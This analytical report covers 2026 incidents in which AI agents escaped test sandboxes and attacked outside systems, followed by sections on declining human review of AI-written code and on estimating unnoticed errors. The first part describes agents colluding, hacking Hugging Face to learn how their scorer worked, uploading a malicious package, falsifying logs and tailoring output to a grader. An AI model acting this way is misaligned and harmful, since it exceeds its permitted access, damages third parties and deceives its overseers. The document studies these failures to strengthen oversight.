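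There may be nobody outside the company watching when it tests an agent, whereas customers can see a bad answer. In July 2026, OpenAI was testing how well its models could find and exploit security weaknesses. The agents were supposed to be cut off from the internet, but hundreds of them reached it and attacked Hugging Face, a website where developers share AI models and data.

Anthropic then searched the records of its own security tests and found that Claude models had broken into three organisations' systems while trying to solve practice exercises. The table gives dates from the companies' own accounts, including those of earlier and later problems inside OpenAI.

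| Incident (2026) | Date of event | Who or what noticed first | Date the developer knew | Public disclosure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI agents reach the internet during training | By 26 May | An OpenAI team | Around 26 May, in part | August |
| OpenAI agents take over an internal software store | 26 June | A monitoring tool, on 27 June | 5 July | August |
| OpenAI agents break into Hugging Face | 11–13 July | Hugging Face, which announced it on 16 July | 20 July | 21 July |
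| OpenAI agents break into part of OpenAI's own cloud systems | 19 July | A monitoring tool, the same day | 19–20 July | August |
| Claude models break into three organisations | From April | Anthropic, searching old records on 23 July | 24 July | 30 July |

OpenAI's technical report on the attack, published on 26 August, describes how the company learned of its role. The day after Hugging Face announced the break-in, OpenAI contacted Hugging Face as a customer to ask whether OpenAI's data was affected. On 19 July a monitoring tool raised an alert about OpenAI's internal systems that had no apparent link to Hugging Face. The next day staff found Hugging Face passwords and keys among files the agents had stored, and asked Hugging Face to cancel them. Hugging Face had already replaced two of them after the break-in. *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack* (Willison, 2026) gives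 the same account, based on a talk OpenAI gave at the Black Hat security conference.

OpenAI took nine days from the first intrusion to discover that it was the attacker. Each company had part of the evidence. Hugging Face had found the name of an OpenAI server in its investigation, and OpenAI had the stolen credentials. If the agents hadn't also attacked OpenAI's own systems, OpenAI would have had no alert on 19 July and might have had to learn of its role from Hugging Face.

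Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) reports that the two affected organisations the company had managed to reach had not noticed anything. In one of the incidents, Claude uploaded a malicious software package to PyPI, a public library of Python programs. PyPI's security system removed the package after about an hour, by which time it had run on 15 real systems. Even after the removal, Anthropic didn't know that Claude had written the package.

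The earliest of these incidents dates from April, so Anthropic's longest detection delay was between 85 and 114 days. Once the review began, it took one more day to identify all three. Anthropic calls the review proactive, which is fair in that no victim had complained, but it began two days after OpenAI's announcement and in response to it.

### Warnings that staff saw and set aside

OpenAI had several chances to stop its agents earlier. In late May an internal team saw agents leaving messages for each other in a software store they all used, and reaching the internet without permission. On 27 June a monitoring tool picked up suspicious activity, and staff traced it to agents in a security test. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that the people on call then decided the test could continue.

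The software store stopped working on 4 July. Staff investigated the next day, found that agents had taken control of the store, and took it offline. They rebuilt it with new restrictions and told the supplier about the weakness. But the leaders responsible for handling incidents hadn't understood that the agents were working together. Security tests resumed on 7 July, and by the next day agents had reached the internet again.

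These people had noticed that something was wrong and were able to act, so more monitoring, the usual remedy, would have solved only part of the problem. They treated each event as a local fault they could contain or repair. A broken software store looks like an ordinary technical problem, and only someone who has also heard about the messages in May would see what it might mean. OpenAI has since said that odd behaviour by agents doesn't fit neatly into its existing categories of safety and security incidents, and that its specialist teams need to look at such events together.

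OpenAI claims that its current monitoring would have alerted its security team more than a day before the agents broke into Hugging Face. This is plausible, but the company calculated this after it knew what to look for. An alert would have prevented the attack only if somebody had stopped the test, and nobody stopped it on 27 June.

Under a new rule at OpenAI, people who receive the most serious alerts are expected to pause the activity if they can't establish within 30 minutes that the alert is a false alarm. This seems to reverse the earlier default, under which a test kept running unless someone had a good reason to stop it. OpenAI is also working on a way to end a test automatically when nobody answers the alert. False alarms will take up researchers' time, and if there are many of them, people will be tempted to label alerts false too readily.

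Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (31 August 2026) describes how the company checks training environments, the practice tasks on which a model earns rewards. Some of these tasks reward a model for cheating. Automated monitors flagged faulty environments, but human reviewers sometimes dismissed the warnings as false alarms, so the environments stayed in use longer than they should have. For example, if only one warning in 50 were real, a reviewer who dismissed all of them would be right 98% of the time but would miss every real fault.

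Anthropic had caught another fault earlier. In February 2026 staff noticed that a model in training was writing notes to a "reviewer" whom nobody had mentioned, a sign that it was learning to tailor its output to whatever was scoring it. They discarded three days of training, changed the training environments and resumed from an earlier copy of the model. They could do this because they recognised the notes as a symptom while the fault was still easy to fix.

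### Searching old records

Anthropic's search covered 141,006 test runs in which Claude could have had internet access. Six of them, or about one in 23,500, were involved in the three incidents. Before July, Anthropic monitored some high-risk tests live, but it mostly ran automated reviews afterwards on only a sample of the records. Sampling works well for finding common errors but often misses rare ones. A random 1% sample would have had about a 6% chance of including any of the six runs, and a 10% sample would have missed them all about half the time.

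An AI developer can feasibly search all of its records because programs can read them. The search needs a fairly precise description of what to look for, and another company's incident can supply one. Anthropic could have searched for signs of internet access at any time before 21 July, but nobody had a particular reason to. It had told Claude that there was no internet access in these tests. Because of a misunderstanding between Anthropic and Irregular, the firm that ran the test environment, neither company knew that this was false.

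Anthropic found three incidents but hasn't published how many real incidents its search would be expected to miss. It could estimate this by planting a few made-up records of a break-in among the 141,006 and counting how many the search returns. The search looked for only one kind of fault, so it provides little evidence about others. In August, Anthropic also ran automated monitors over recent internal tests. They found several wrongly configured environments that models had used, though none had led to a break-in elsewhere.

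OpenAI has searched millions of records from past training and tests for behaviour like that in the July attack. It reports that agents used other people's Hugging Face accounts in May, during unrelated research, and the search appears to have uncovered at least some of this. Old records can therefore show when a problem started, which is often before the incident that prompted the search.

Other employers can run similar searches on a smaller scale. For example, after Deloitte's invented references became public, a rival consultancy could have checked the references in its own reports from the past year. Few companies seem to do this, perhaps because finding an error would create an awkward duty to tell clients. Anthropic told the affected organisations three days after it identified the incidents, with a weekend in between, and told the public three days after that. OpenAI told Hugging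 Face on the day it made the connection.

A search also depends on the records being complete and honest. In the OpenAI case some of them weren't, as the outside investigators discovered.

### What the companies left out

Anthropic's two product postmortems and OpenAI's account of its sycophantic update are unusually frank about why tests didn't catch the faults. OpenAI also described its decision to release the update and the evidence for and against it, but not how many testers had doubts or how strong those doubts were. Readers can learn something from OpenAI's account about weighing testers' impressions against numerical results.

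OpenAI's report on the Hugging Face attack is 37 pages long and includes a detailed timeline, but it doesn't explain the decision of 27 June. It doesn't say what the on-call staff knew about the agents' activity, whether they could easily have stopped the test, or whether they expected trouble for stopping it. A blameless review would need these details and could include them without naming anyone. OpenAI says that the report concentrates on technical lessons and that it is separately reviewing how it responds to such incidents. The company concedes that some early signals "could have triggered an earlier response".

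Forlini (2026) points out in *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face* that the report also omits the instructions researchers gave the agents. Hugging Face's own postmortem, published four weeks earlier, contains more technical evidence. Some secrecy is reasonable, since a full description of the attack could help someone repeat it, but withholding the wording of a test instruction is harder to justify.

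Anthropic doesn't name the three organisations or date each incident. In July it considered the incidents closer to an operational failure than to a failure of *alignment* (how well a model's behaviour matches what its developers intend), and stressed that the models had been told they were in a simulation. But by the end of August it described an operational failure and two alignment problems: the models may have explained away evidence that the internet was real, and they were willing to do harm to complete a narrow task.

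The July post and the revision draw on the same facts but differ in how much weight Anthropic gave to four runs in which an older model eventually recognised that its target was real. None of the four stopped for that reason. An explanation that stresses a wrong setting is also more comfortable for a company that sells the model, as "user error" was for Amazon. To its credit, Anthropic revised the explanation in public within about a month and called it preliminary.

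None of these accounts blames an individual. Anthropic mentions its misunderstanding with Irregular but says it is approaching the repairs as if the responsibility were its own, in keeping with a "blameless postmortem culture". It paused external security tests of unreleased models and now requires testers to confirm before each test that the environment is sealed. OpenAI shut down the research model that had led the attack and withdrew the test.

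### What outside investigators added

OpenAI invited METR and Redwood Research, two organisations that study the risks of advanced AI, to examine the agents' behaviour. Two people from METR and one from Redwood spent six days at OpenAI's offices. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) came out the same day as OpenAI's report.

OpenAI's report says that the agents wanted to cheat by finding the answers to their tasks, but METR's investigators found that the agents could already produce the answers within hours of making contact with each other. They attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the automatic scorer worked, because they believed it would reject answers obtained in the wrong way. OpenAI hadn't included such a check. If a company only hides the answers better, agents will still have the same reason to attack whatever holds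 information about the scoring.

METR also found that about 1,200 agents exchanged over 70,000 messages and files, and that roughly 700 joined the attack. Many of them had tasks that were impossible to complete as intended. The test's designers hadn't meant to include such tasks, but it can be hard to tell whether a particular weakness can be exploited.

Agents had falsified parts of about 7% of the records METR evaluated. The changes METR saw were all small, but records are nearly all the evidence a reviewer has about an agent, as argued in the previous section, and Anthropic's search depended on them entirely. To check these records, developers will need others that agents can't access, such as network logs kept on a separate system.

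METR disclosed limits on its independence in its report. OpenAI chose the period and the questions, and could remove non-public information from the text. METR says OpenAI removed nothing important to the conclusions, except where the report notes otherwise. METR took no payment but accepted free use of OpenAI's models, worth roughly $400,000, for its experiments. It also acknowledges that a harsh report might discourage other companies from inviting investigators and that this influenced some of its editing, but it stands by its conclusions.

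Three people could not read all of the roughly 1,300 very long records, so they delegated much of the analysis to AI agents that they call "often-unreliable". Their counts may therefore contain unnoticed errors. Their presence did improve the evidence, because after they pointed out gaps in the data in two drafts, OpenAI invited them back and supplied more complete sets.

METR's task excluded the earlier incidents in training, the later break-in to OpenAI's own systems and how OpenAI had investigated. The investigators didn't see OpenAI's report before it was published. We can therefore learn a good deal from their work about what the agents did, but almost nothing about why staff took so long to stop them. OpenAI says CrowdStrike, a security firm it had retained to assist its lawyers, helped validate key findings. This offers some reassurance about the technical facts, but the public still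 relies mainly on OpenAI's own account of who knew what in May and June.

METR has since called on developers to track such incidents and let independent researchers lead or review the investigation of the worst ones, according to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations*. Those researchers would need to run the models and examine the training data. METR has documented 44 incidents in which agents from major developers acted against their users' intentions, escaped from test environments or faked results.

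An invited investigator can see only what the company agrees to show. Public authorities can demand documents, and Alabama's attorney general has sent OpenAI a subpoena over the attack, Axios reported. Other states have asked the company to preserve its records. Lawyers may then advise staff to write less down, which would weaken the next internal review. Aviation handles a similar conflict by investigating accidents separately from determining liability. AI developers have no equivalent investigator yet. Anthropic was still planning its own outside review with METR at the end of August.

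## Coding agents and the gradual loss of checking

In the weeks before the attack on Hugging Face, OpenAI's staff more than once saw agents do things their tests didn't allow, and each time the testing continued or soon resumed. The sociologist Diane Vaughan found a similar pattern at NASA in her study of the loss of the space shuttle Challenger, which she called the normalisation of deviance. Ordinary work with AI tools may drift in the same way. Programming offers some of the best evidence, because software teams keep records of who reviewed each change.

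### From Challenger to language models

Vaughan's book *The Challenger Launch Decision* (1996) is about the O-rings, rubber rings that sealed the joints of the shuttle's booster rockets. Hot gas was not supposed to reach them. After the shuttle's second flight, in 1981, engineers found that gas had eroded one. They explained the erosion and concluded that the seal still had a safe margin. That flight and later ones with similar damage ended safely, so engineers came to expect some erosion. Wright (2025) writes in *Normalization of Deviance* that officials repeatedly approved flights despite a known problem. On 28 January 1986, after an unusually cold night, a joint failed and the shuttle broke apart 73 seconds into its flight, killing all seven people on board.

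Vaughan did not think NASA's staff had knowingly broken the rules. They had followed the official procedure for accepting a risk, with an engineering analysis at each step. The standard itself had changed, so they didn't think they were departing from it.

In December 2025 the security researcher Johann Rehberger argued that companies are going through the same process with language models, increasingly treating their output as reliable despite knowing that it isn't. His essay deals largely with security, including *prompt injection*, in which an attacker hides instructions for an AI agent in a web page or document. According to daily.dev's summary of the essay, *The Normalization of Deviance in AI*, companies mistake the absence of successful attacks for security, and competition pushes them to bypass safeguards such as human oversight. Willison (2025), in *The Normalization of Deviance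 in AI*, shares the concern and wonders whether anyone will care before an attack causes serious economic harm.

The comparison works well for how people interpret a record with no visible failures. NASA could learn little from a run of safe launches about how close the seals were to failing, and an office can learn just as little about the accuracy of AI drafts from a lack of complaints if nobody has looked for errors. Past experience is an even worse guide to attacks, because attackers can start whenever they have enough to gain.

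The two cases also differ. NASA recovered the boosters and measured the damage after each flight, so its engineers had the evidence but misjudged it. An office that stops checking AI output also stops collecting evidence of errors. Language models do improve, unlike the booster joints, which didn't become safer with each launch, so people who relax their checks may be responding to a real change. Most AI errors are also small and reversible. Finally, NASA had a written standard to depart from, whereas many workplaces have never decided how much AI output people should check, so nobody can tell when they are checking less than they should.

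### How missed errors rise while recorded errors fall

Suppose a software team makes 1,000 changes a month, of which 20 are faulty. Its reviewers catch 80% of the faults, so they find 16 and miss 4. Over the next year the reviewers get used to seeing good work, and their detection rate falls to 40%. They now find 8 of the 20 faults and miss 12. The team logs half as many faults as before, while three times as many reach customers.

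Nobody is likely to notice while this is happening. A steady slide over twelve months lowers the number of recorded errors by less than one a month, and a count that averages 16 normally varies by about four anyway. A better tool or a larger workload can obscure the picture further:

| | Faulty changes | Detection rate | Found | Missed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| At the start | 20 | 80% | 16 | 4 |
| Reviewers catch less | 20 | 40% | 8 | 12 |
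| The tool also makes half as many faults | 10 | 40% | 4 | 6 |
| The team also makes three times as many changes | 30 | 40% | 12 | 18 |

Reviewers now miss 60% of faults instead of 20%, so customers would be better off only if the tool cut its faults by more than two thirds. In the last row, the tool is twice as good as at the start and the log is shorter, but customers get more than four times as many faults.

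Reviewers may catch a smaller share of errors even if they mean to be as careful as before, because people miss rare things more often than common ones. In *Rare items often missed in visual searches* (2005), Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner had volunteers look for tools in cluttered pictures, a task modelled on screening airport luggage. The volunteers missed 7% of the tools when half of the pictures contained one, but 30% when only one picture in 100 did. They also stopped searching sooner when they rarely found anything.

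Fleck and Mitroff (2007) found that much of this effect disappeared when people could correct their previous answer, which suggests that many misses came from pressing "no" out of habit. Reading code differs from scanning a picture, so the percentages may not apply to code review. But a reviewer who approves nearly everything could easily develop the same habit, and a better tool gives them fewer reasons to break it.

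### Code review at a company that doubled its output

Programmers usually submit a change as a *pull request*, which colleagues can read and comment on before somebody merges it into the shared code. In *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review*, He, Agarwal and colleagues (2026) followed 802 developers at a software company from January 2024 to April 2026. In June 2025 the company's chief technology officer set a goal of using AI to double the number of merged pull requests per engineer within a year. By April 2026 the average active developer was submitting 44.3 pull requests a month, 2.09 times as many as in early 2025, and the company attributed about 90% of its pull requests to AI.

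The number of pull requests rose 3.1-fold, but the number of reviewers rose only 1.5-fold, so each reviewer had about twice as many to review.

| | Before the target | By April 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Pull requests that a person reviewed | 89% | 68% |
| Pull requests on which a reviewer wrote a comment | 39% | 21% |
| Pull requests that an AI tool reviewed | 19% | 84% |
| Median size of a pull request | 35 lines | 61 lines |

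The percentages understate the change because the company later had 310 pull requests for every 100 in early 2025. On that scale, the number with no human review rose ninefold, from 11 to about 99, while the number with written comments rose from about 39 to 65. The median reviewer still commented on only about three a month while approving roughly twice as many without comment. Reviewers can read code carefully and approve it without commenting, so the records don't show how many of these approvals were real checks.

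He and colleagues conclude that the company kept pace by bypassing human review rather than reviewing faster. Some of this was deliberate. Late in the study, the company began routing some pull requests through AI review and automatic approval, so drift does not explain the whole decline.

### Why a flat revert rate proves little

The company's quality figures barely moved. Reverts, in which developers undo a merged change, made up a slightly smaller share of pull requests than before. He and colleagues call the merge rate essentially flat, but their footnote puts it at 91% before and 85% after. The unmerged share therefore rose from 9% to 15%, possibly because reviewers or authors were rejecting more bad work.

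Developers revert only the faults that somebody notices, so the number of reverts can stay the same while faults increase. A team that merges four faulty changes a month and reverts half of them records two reverts. If it later merges 12 a month but notices and reverts only one in six, it still records two. The share noticed could fall if fewer people knew the code well enough to recognise a fault, or if more of the faults were subtle.

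Developers can also repair a fault with a new change instead of reverting the old one. He and colleagues estimate that bug fixes per developer grew 2.6-fold as people used more AI, compared with 1.8-fold for all pull requests, but they couldn't tell whether these fixes dealt with old faults or new ones. In the week after submitting an AI-written change, developers were 5.3 percentage points more likely to submit a bug fix than after other changes, but they were also 4.8 points more likely to submit a new feature, so they may simply have been busier.

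Still, the flat revert rate is some evidence of quality. If missed faults had tripled and people had kept noticing the same share of them, reverts would have tripled too. The AI reviewers may also have caught many of the faults that people no longer looked for. He and colleagues read their results as evidence against a sudden drop in quality, but they don't rule out problems that their measures miss, such as code becoming harder to maintain.

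### Whether reviewers go easier on AI-written code

The evidence is mixed on whether reviewers approve AI-written code too readily because they trust it. At the company that He and colleagues studied, AI-written changes drew about 9% more human comments than similar changes by the same author and took about 20% longer to get through review. *How Do AI Coding Agents Contribute to Software Development?*, a 2026 comparison of five coding agents, found that the agents' pull requests were merged faster on average than people's, but those from four of the five drew more comments. Yoshioka, Monno and colleagues (2026), in *Let's Make Every Pull Request Meaningful*, note earlier reports that projects merge AI-generated pull requests less often than human ones.

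Other findings suggest lighter checking. In the open-source projects covered by *On Autopilot?* (2026), most pull requests that people wrote with AI were closed without an explicit review. Developers with little previous involvement in the code got such changes approved faster and with less scrutiny than core members did.

*Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) covers public code from 224 organisations, most of them AI developers. People reviewed AI-written pull requests less often than other pull requests, by a median of 8.1 percentage points. The gap disappeared when the researchers weighted the figures by contributor, so a few very productive people may account for it. Among contributors the study calls "fleet operators", apparently people who run many agents at once, the review rate was only about 50% in early 2024, before such agents were in use. It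 later fell below 30%, or to about 40% in projects that were active throughout.

Volume therefore seems to explain more of the decline than misplaced trust does. If so, telling reviewers to be more sceptical of AI-written code won't help much, because they may already be sceptical of the changes they have time to read.

### How users supervise a coding agent

People who use a coding agent also have to check what it does as it works. By default, Anthropic's Claude Code asks for permission before it runs a command or changes a file. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) describes how users' habits change with experience. According to The Decoder's report on the same data, new users let Claude act without asking in about 20% of sessions, while users with around 750 sessions do so in more than 40%. But experienced users also interrupt Claude more often, in about 9% of its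 turns compared with 5% for new users.

Anthropic's explanation is that beginners approve each step, while experienced users let the agent run and step in when something looks wrong. The experienced users' method may well be better. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* reports that users accept 93% of permission requests and warns of "approval fatigue", when people stop paying close attention to what they approve. Someone who steps in only when necessary has more attention to spare, but they have to be watching at the right moment, and an interruption rate doesn't measure how many mistakes they miss.

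The comparison between new and experienced users has other limits. People who had bad results with the agent may have quit long before their 750th session. Anthropic also cautions that some of the shift may come from users changing the default settings to suit preferences they already had (*Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice*, reprinted in The Greek Courier, 2026).

Among Anthropic's staff, the average number of human interventions per session fell from 5.4 to 3.3 between August and December 2025, while Claude's success rate on their hardest tasks doubled. People intervene less when a tool makes fewer mistakes, but also when they notice fewer of them. The higher success rate favours the first explanation, as long as the tasks counted as successes were actually done correctly.

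### Accountability for checking

The records from software teams show how much people check, but not what makes them careless. Le and Kunz (2026) looked for a cause in six experiments with 1,370 participants, reported in *When humans stop thinking*. They define AI complacency as deliberately neglecting to check AI output. In one experiment, participants played marketing agency employees deciding whether to accept four AI-written posts for a clothing shop. Two posts contradicted the client's instructions, for instance by claiming that the shop never closed. Some participants had to check everything thoroughly and justify their decisions to a manager. Others were told that a basic check was enough and that no manager would review the posts.

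Participants who felt less accountable for checking were more complacent, and more complacent participants accepted more of the wrong posts but not more of the right ones. An experiment with 160 retail workers gave similar results. In another experiment, weak accountability had the strongest effect when the task was complicated and participants had several other urgent jobs, a situation much like that of the reviewers whose workload had doubled.

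The effects were modest. In the marketing experiment, accountability and previous experience with AI together explained about 7% of the variation in complacency. Each participant did only one short task, so the experiments can't show whether people grow more complacent over months.

In the final experiment, complacent participants were more inclined to accept wrong output if they expected to be evaluated on how well they had followed procedure, but not if they expected to be evaluated on results. Le and Kunz didn't measure whether people reported their errors, though, so penalising skipped checks, as suggested earlier, still looks safer than holding people accountable for results, provided that the check involves more than ticking a box.

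Surveys by software vendors about unchecked AI output are weaker evidence. They rely on people to report their own habits, and the sponsor often sells a product meant to fix the problem. A single survey, such as the Resume Now poll mentioned earlier, also can't show that checking has declined over time.

### The case for checking less

People who check less may be right to do so. People rarely add up a spreadsheet's columns by hand, because the errors they might find aren't worth the time. As an AI tool improves, each check finds fewer errors but takes as long as before, so a team that never relaxed its checks would waste more effort every year.

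Code review may also find fewer faults than people assume. *Code Reviews Do Not Find Bugs* (Czerwonka, Greiler and Tilford, 2015) reported that only about 15% of reviewers' comments at Microsoft pointed to a possible defect. Review causes delays too. At the company with the doubling target, the slowest tenth of pull requests with a commented review took about three days or more in 2026, and some of those may have been fixes that customers were waiting for.

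Anthropic argues that its models can handle more autonomy than users give them. It cites METR's estimate that Claude Opus 4.5 could complete tasks that take a person nearly five hours, with a 50% success rate. An agent that fails that often needs checking, and Anthropic has a commercial interest in the argument because it sells the agent. The argument is stronger for easier tasks and for newer models, which are more capable.

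A check is worth making when the loss it can be expected to prevent exceeds its cost:

p × d × L > c

Here p is the chance that a change is faulty, d is the chance that the check finds the fault, L is the loss if the fault gets through, and c is the cost of the check. Suppose a review costs £20 of a developer's time and a fault that reaches customers costs £2,000. In the earlier example, 2% of changes were faulty and reviewers caught 80% of the faults. The average review therefore prevented 0.02 × 0.8 × £2,000 = £32 of losses, more than the £20 it cost.

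A year later reviewers find 8 faults a month instead of 16, so an average review prevents only £16 of losses. The manager considers dropping reviews altogether. But the same 8 could mean either that the tool has improved or that the reviewers have slipped:

| | The tool has improved | The reviewers have slipped |
|---|---|---|
| Faulty changes per 1,000 | 10 | 20 |
| Detection rate | 80% | 40% |
| Faults found | 8 | 8 |
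| Monthly cost with careful reviews (80% detection) | £24,000 | £28,000 |
| Monthly cost with no reviews | £20,000 | £40,000 |

Dropping reviews saves £4,000 a month if the tool has improved, but if the reviewers have become less careful, it costs £12,000 a month more than careful reviews would. The manager needs to know how many changes are actually faulty, which requires somebody to check at least some of them carefully. Dropping reviews would also mean no new error figures, so nobody would know if a model update or an unfamiliar kind of work raised the error rate again.

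The rule is therefore a good reason to check less when a team has recently measured its error rate, but not when the only evidence is a short error log. It also leaves out what reviewers learn about how the code works, which helps them find later faults. Nor does it account for who bears the loss from missed errors, which is usually customers or colleagues rather than the developer who saved time by skipping the check.

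### Measures against the drift

Under the same rule, teams should check some changes much more carefully than others. With the figures above, a careful review pays for itself if more than one in 80 changes is faulty. For a change to a payment system that could cost £200,000, the threshold is one in 8,000. For a label on an internal page that could cost £20, no error rate would justify the review. He and colleagues recommend deciding in advance which pull requests can skip human review, tracking the code that people no longer read, and setting targets for how many changes people review and how thoroughly.

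They didn't test this advice, and sorting changes by risk can go wrong. A small change isn't necessarily safe. For example, the instruction that made Claude Code write worse code in April only limited the length of its messages. An agent that rates the risk of its own changes could also make the same mistake in the rating as in the code.

Smaller changes should be easier to check. In 2006 SmartBear, a company that sells code-review software, published a study of 2,500 reviews at Cisco in which reviewers found fewer defects per line in changes longer than a few hundred lines. The study was observational, so the larger changes may have differed in other ways. But splitting one big change into ten produces ten approval requests, which could worsen approval fatigue, and some faults appear only when the pieces run together.

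Limiting the number of changes would most directly address what happened at the company in the study. If ten reviewers can each do five careful reviews a day, the team can properly check 50 changes a day, however many its agents write. The team could stop developers from opening new pull requests while too many are waiting for review. The company would lose some of the extra output it bought the tools for. Nobody appears to have measured how much such a limit would raise the detection rate.

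Planted errors can help keep reviewers alert as well as test them. In later experiments, Wolfe's group found that people missed fewer rare targets after short bursts of practice in which targets were common and they got feedback on their answers. Airports use a related method, in which software adds images of weapons to X-rays of real bags. Software teams could plant faults in a test copy of their code, as long as they removed every one before release.

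A team that relaxes its checking should still keep a fixed minimum of full checks. For instance, it could pick 50 of the 1,000 monthly changes at random and have somebody who hasn't seen the first review spend an hour on each. At £60 an hour, this costs £3,000 a month, much less than reviewing everything. The team would gradually learn whether the tool or the reviewers had changed. It could learn little from a single month, because 50 changes with a 2% fault rate contain only one fault on average (the next section covers how to interpret such samples).

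The team has to keep doing the minimum checks in busy weeks, since that is when people first skip a check and find that nothing goes wrong. Writing down each decision to relax a standard is useful but may not be enough, because NASA also documented its decisions about the O-rings before the Challenger accident. A team should also compare its results with its original standard, because comparing each month only with the one before makes a slow decline hard to see.

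## Estimating how many errors nobody has noticed

An organisation can estimate how many errors remain undiscovered by making random checks, such as the 50 a month suggested for the software team, by having two reviewers work independently, or by planting errors. All three methods take more work than starting with an existing public record of AI incidents.

### What incident databases leave out

The AI Incident Database is a public collection of cases in which an AI system allegedly caused or nearly caused harm. Contributors submit cases, mostly from news reports, and editors review them. *The Quiet Path from Seemingly Minor Design Errors to Workplace AI Incidents* (De Miguel Velázquez, Šćepanović and colleagues, 2026) used the language model GPT-5 to identify which of the 1,256 incidents recorded up to November 2025 happened at work. The model picked 286. To test it, two researchers labelled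 100 incidents themselves and rewrote the prompt to correct the model's mistakes. They then retested it on the same 100 incidents, so it may be less accurate on the rest.

The researchers matched 214 of the 286 incidents to particular tasks, such as gathering legal research. Workers who knew the tasks had rated what kind of AI they would want for each, using 12 pairs of opposite traits such as "imaginative" and "practical". GPT-5 judged from the news reports whether the AI had shown the unwanted trait and whether the incident would have happened without that trait. By this test, a mismatch between the AI and workers' preferences caused 179 of the 214 incidents (84%). Most often, the AI was "basic" when workers wanted it to be "precise". Almost any wrong answer can count as imprecise, which makes a high percentage likely.

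De Miguel Velázquez and colleagues attribute 74% of these mismatches to developers' design choices, although their counts (293 of 378) give 78%. They surveyed 197 developers in the United States about the same tasks and held developers responsible for a mismatch if the developers' preferences also differed from the workers'. The developers surveyed hadn't necessarily built any of the systems involved, so the result is weak evidence about who caused a particular incident, though it is decent evidence that developers and workers want different things from AI.

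None of this shows how common errors are. Like Charlotin's database of court cases, this one leaves out errors that nobody noticed, such as the delivery company's 18%. *From Incidents to Insights* (2025) says that the press favours surprising or controversial cases, and that contributors submit only a very small fraction of those. *Safe by Benchmark, Unsafe in Practice* (2026), which covers incidents involving children, warns that such records also favour sudden events over harm that builds up slowly. According to *Whose Risks Count?* (2026), they also overrepresent large, English-speaking organisations.

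The number of recorded AI incidents depends heavily on how people collect them. *A pragmatic classification framework for AI incident monitoring* (2026) counted 1,460 incidents in the AI Incident Database and 9,218 in a similar monitor run by the OECD, an intergovernmental organisation. Both rely on news reports, so comparing them wouldn't reveal errors that nobody has noticed.

### Two independent reviewers

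Comparing two lists can work when two people have searched the same material separately. Suppose two reviewers check a batch of AI summaries. The first finds 12 errors and the second finds 10, and six errors are on both lists. The first reviewer found six of the second's ten, which suggests a detection rate of 60%. If 12 errors are 60% of the total, the total is 20:

total errors = errors A found × errors B found ÷ errors both found = 12 × 10 ÷ 6 = 20

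One reviewer found 12 errors and the other found 10, including 6 that both found, so together they found 16 different errors. The estimated total is 20 (12 × 10 ÷ 6), which leaves about four that neither noticed. Ecologists use the same method, called capture-recapture, to estimate how many fish are in a lake.

The estimate is rough because the numbers are so small. A standard correction for small samples gives 19.4, with a 95% interval that reaches about 25, so anywhere from zero to nine errors could remain unnoticed. *What Prediction Markets Can See* (2026) applied the corrected formula to two automated searches of a sample of 2,000 prediction markets, where people bet on future events. One search flagged 49 markets, the other flagged 56, and both flagged 30 of the same ones. Together they flagged 75 different markets, and the formula put the total at about 91 (95% interval 78 to 104).

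The formula assumes that an error the first reviewer missed is as easy for the second to find as any other, so the estimate is too low when both reviewers tend to miss the same errors. Suppose the summaries also contain 20 wrong figures that neither reviewer can recognise, because neither has the source documents. The reviewers still find 12 and 10 errors, with six in common, so the formula still gives a total of 20, but the summaries contain 40.

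Software engineers have used the method on code and design documents since 1992, according to *Capture-recapture in software inspections after 10 years research* (2004). An early study, *An Experimental Evaluation of Capture-Recapture in Software Inspections*, notes that real inspections don't fully meet the formula's assumptions, so it underestimates the remaining faults. *Quantitative evaluation of capture-recapture models to control software inspections* found that with fewer than four inspectors, no version of the method was accurate enough and the underestimates were substantial. A company with only two reviewers should treat the result as a minimum.

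Two experts can miss many of the same cancers in breast screening. In *Inter-observer variability in mammography screening*, single radiologists detected 63.9% of cancers on average, and pairs who discussed their disagreements detected 68.6%. If two radiologists at that single-reader rate missed cancers independently of each other, together they would have found about 87%. Some of the cancers that both missed probably didn't show on the scan.

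A second reading can still be worthwhile. In *Impact of the second reader on screening outcome at blinded double reading*, which covered 99,013 screens, a second radiologist who didn't know the first one's verdict raised the number of cancers found from 616 to 698. The second reading also led to 530 more false alarms.

Screening programmes also learn about some of their misses later, when women develop symptoms. In *Cost-Effectiveness of Double Reading versus Single Reading of Mammograms*, double reading of 28,636 women's scans found 148 cancers, and another 16 surfaced between screening rounds. *AI for interpreting screening mammograms* describes how radiologists looked again at the old scans for 729 cancers and separated those that had been visible from those nobody could reasonably have seen. When an old AI error turns up, a company could likewise check what its reviewers had in front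 of them at the time. If the error wasn't visible in that material, asking them to read more carefully wouldn't have helped.

Reviewers also need to agree in advance on what counts as an error. In abdominal scans described in *Added value of double reading in diagnostic radiology, a systematic review*, the second reader disagreed with the first in 17% of cases, but this changed treatment in only 3%. If one reviewer counts clumsy wording and the other counts only wrong facts, their lists will overlap little and the formula will greatly overestimate the total.

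### Planted errors

Suppose somebody plants 20 errors in a batch of AI drafts, and the reviewers catch 12 of them, or 60%. They also find 30 real errors. If they catch real errors at the same rate, then:

total real errors = real errors found ÷ share of planted errors found = 30 ÷ 0.6 = 50

About 20 real errors would remain, but this estimate is imprecise because only 20 errors were planted. The reviewers' true detection rate could be from 39% to 78% (by Wilson's formula), which puts the total number of real errors between 38 and 78. Planting 100 errors and catching 60 would narrow that total to between 43 and 60.

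The method underestimates how many errors remain if planted errors are easier to find than real ones. For example, if reviewers catch 60% of the planted errors but only 30 of the 75 real ones (40%), 45 real errors remain, but the method estimates 20.

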